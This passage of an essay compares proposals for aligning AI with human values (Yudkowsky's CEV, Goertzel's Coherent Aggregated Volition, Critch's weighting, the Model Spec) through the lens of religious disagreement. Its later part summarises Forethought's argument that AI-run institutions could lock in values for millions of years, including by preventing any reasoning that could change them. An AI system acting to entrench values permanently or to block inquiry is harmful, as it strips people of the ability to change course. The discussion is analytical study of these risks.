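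The instruction might also need separate parts for Catholic, Sunni and Hindu teaching, and people who share a religion often disagree about what follows from it. Someone who believes God's existence is necessary might have nothing to write in the part that begins "if there is no God".

Conditional instructions have more in common with Critch's design than they seem to. He suggests reading an owner's starting weight as the probability that her whole outlook, both her beliefs about the world and her values, is correct. He calls this reading a bit unnatural because it depends on an invented variable that connects how the world works with what the machine ought to pursue. But it is natural for a religion that claims God both made the world and commands certain acts. On this reading, choosing the starting weights means choosing the probability of each faith.

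### People's values as they are

Designers could instead stop trying to correct anyone. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to CEV for trying to correct people. He rewrote Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI discovers that Fred is drawn to her because she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a more self-aware Fred would be disgusted by this, and concludes that Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of anything that treated him this way, and supposes most people would be too.

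In Goertzel's alternative, the AI looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four measures: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. He includes beliefs because people usually define their goals in terms of them, as the believer does when she says she wants to respect what belongs to God. He thinks the AI should lean towards factual accuracy but not always let it override people's preferences, because it is hard to tell how anyone would react to losing a false belief they had built their goals on.

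This idealizes people's views less than CEV does, but it does more than record what they want now. To be consistent, the AI must choose between "Jesus is the son of God" and "Jesus is not the son of God", even though well over a billion people hold each view. Similarity to existing beliefs might favour a single creator, because Christians, Muslims and Jews together make up more than half of humanity. The measure of evidence might favour atheism, depending on how much a religious experience counts. Goertzel suggests that the AI could define evidence partly by averaging people's own standards, but a minority with unusual standards would then have little influence on the definition.

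Goertzel acknowledges that his method leaves many such choices open, and says that different groups might well argue for different settings. He sees this as a strength, and suspects that CEV would have the same property if anyone spelled it out as precisely.

He also gives a reason to distrust gradual correction. In experiments with a reasoning program, he started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fitted better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though another consistent set was quite close to the original. A believer troubled by a contradiction between two doctrines might be able to resolve it with a small change, but an AI that repaired her beliefs one at a time could take her far from her religion.

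The believer might like that Goertzel's AI would change as people changed. If Fred is going to realize that he shouldn't marry Susie, Goertzel wants him to realize it himself. In the same way, the believer could keep or lose her faith in her own time, and the AI would follow. The drawback, which Goertzel admits, is that the AI would probably inherit more of humanity's bad qualities. Someone whose neighbours think that apostates deserve to die might prefer an AI that extrapolates those neighbours a little.

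One compromise would be to let each person reflect by the methods of their own tradition. A Catholic's idealized self would pray and study Church teaching, a Buddhist's would meditate, and an unbeliever's would read science and philosophy. Nobody would have to accept a foreign standard of reasoning, but somebody would still have to decide what each tradition's methods are. Some Catholics rely mainly on the Pope and others on their own conscience, and a wife may not want her husband's version of the tradition applied to her. If a tradition's method is to avoid contrary evidence, for example by filtering what its members read, the AI would help it do so.

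This arrangement would also leave people at least as divided as before. After reflecting, the believer and the unbeliever would have better reasons for the views they started with, so the AI would need one of the other designs to decide what to do about assisted dying.

### Leaving the question open

CEV is supposed to leave humanity's options open where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable to follow. Yudkowsky adds that if spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should put the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

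Yudkowsky also makes it easier for people's extrapolated wishes to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. On the same principle, an AI unsure about religion would not build or close temples, but it might well stop someone from demolishing them all.

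The principle is harder to apply to a dying patient. The believer could say that an AI which listens more carefully for objections should forbid assisted dying, because nobody can undo a death. The unbeliever could say that nobody can undo a month of agony either, and that the AI should hesitate to impose a ban. Asking a programmer to settle the dispute would not help them much, since the programmer also has a view about God.

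Leaving the question open works better for conversation, where an AI can describe several views without acting on any of them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published framework for how its models should behave. The company's announcement of an earlier version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that it encourages models to give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In the study by Israelsen and colleagues, a later OpenAI model, GPT 5.4, gave uneven advice, which suggests that a rule like this is hard to follow.

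Waiting is only useful if people can still change course afterwards. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) would make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions or even trillions of years. Its examples of goals an institution could preserve include ensuring that people revere a particular religion.

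In the past, religions changed as each generation passed them on to the next. An institution run by AI could store an exact record of its values in many places and use error correction to keep the copies accurate. It could even store minds, either simulated human brains or specially designed AIs, and ask them how to apply the values to new situations. If the AIs doing its daily work began to drift, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original mind and ask it to judge them. A church or an atheist state could in effect consult its founders forever. Forethought thinks such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

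Forethought claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. It also considers that every institution willing to think hard about philosophy might eventually arrive at similar values, whatever values it started with. In that case, an institution could preserve a mistaken religion only by refusing to examine certain questions. Forethought describes how an institution might do this by preventing any reasoning that could change its values. An AI that kept religious questions open would therefore have to protect people's freedom to investigate them, which may require a lasting commitment. Forethought notes that institutions such as liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive.

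Not everyone would regard that commitment as neutral. Many Muslims believe that the Qur'an is God's final revelation, and one who does might see nothing wrong with a society that promised to follow it for ever. He would find it odd for an AI to prevent that promise in case humanity changed its mind. An unbeliever would probably welcome the protection, but object if the same rule prevented a permanent guarantee that no religion could ever again control the law.
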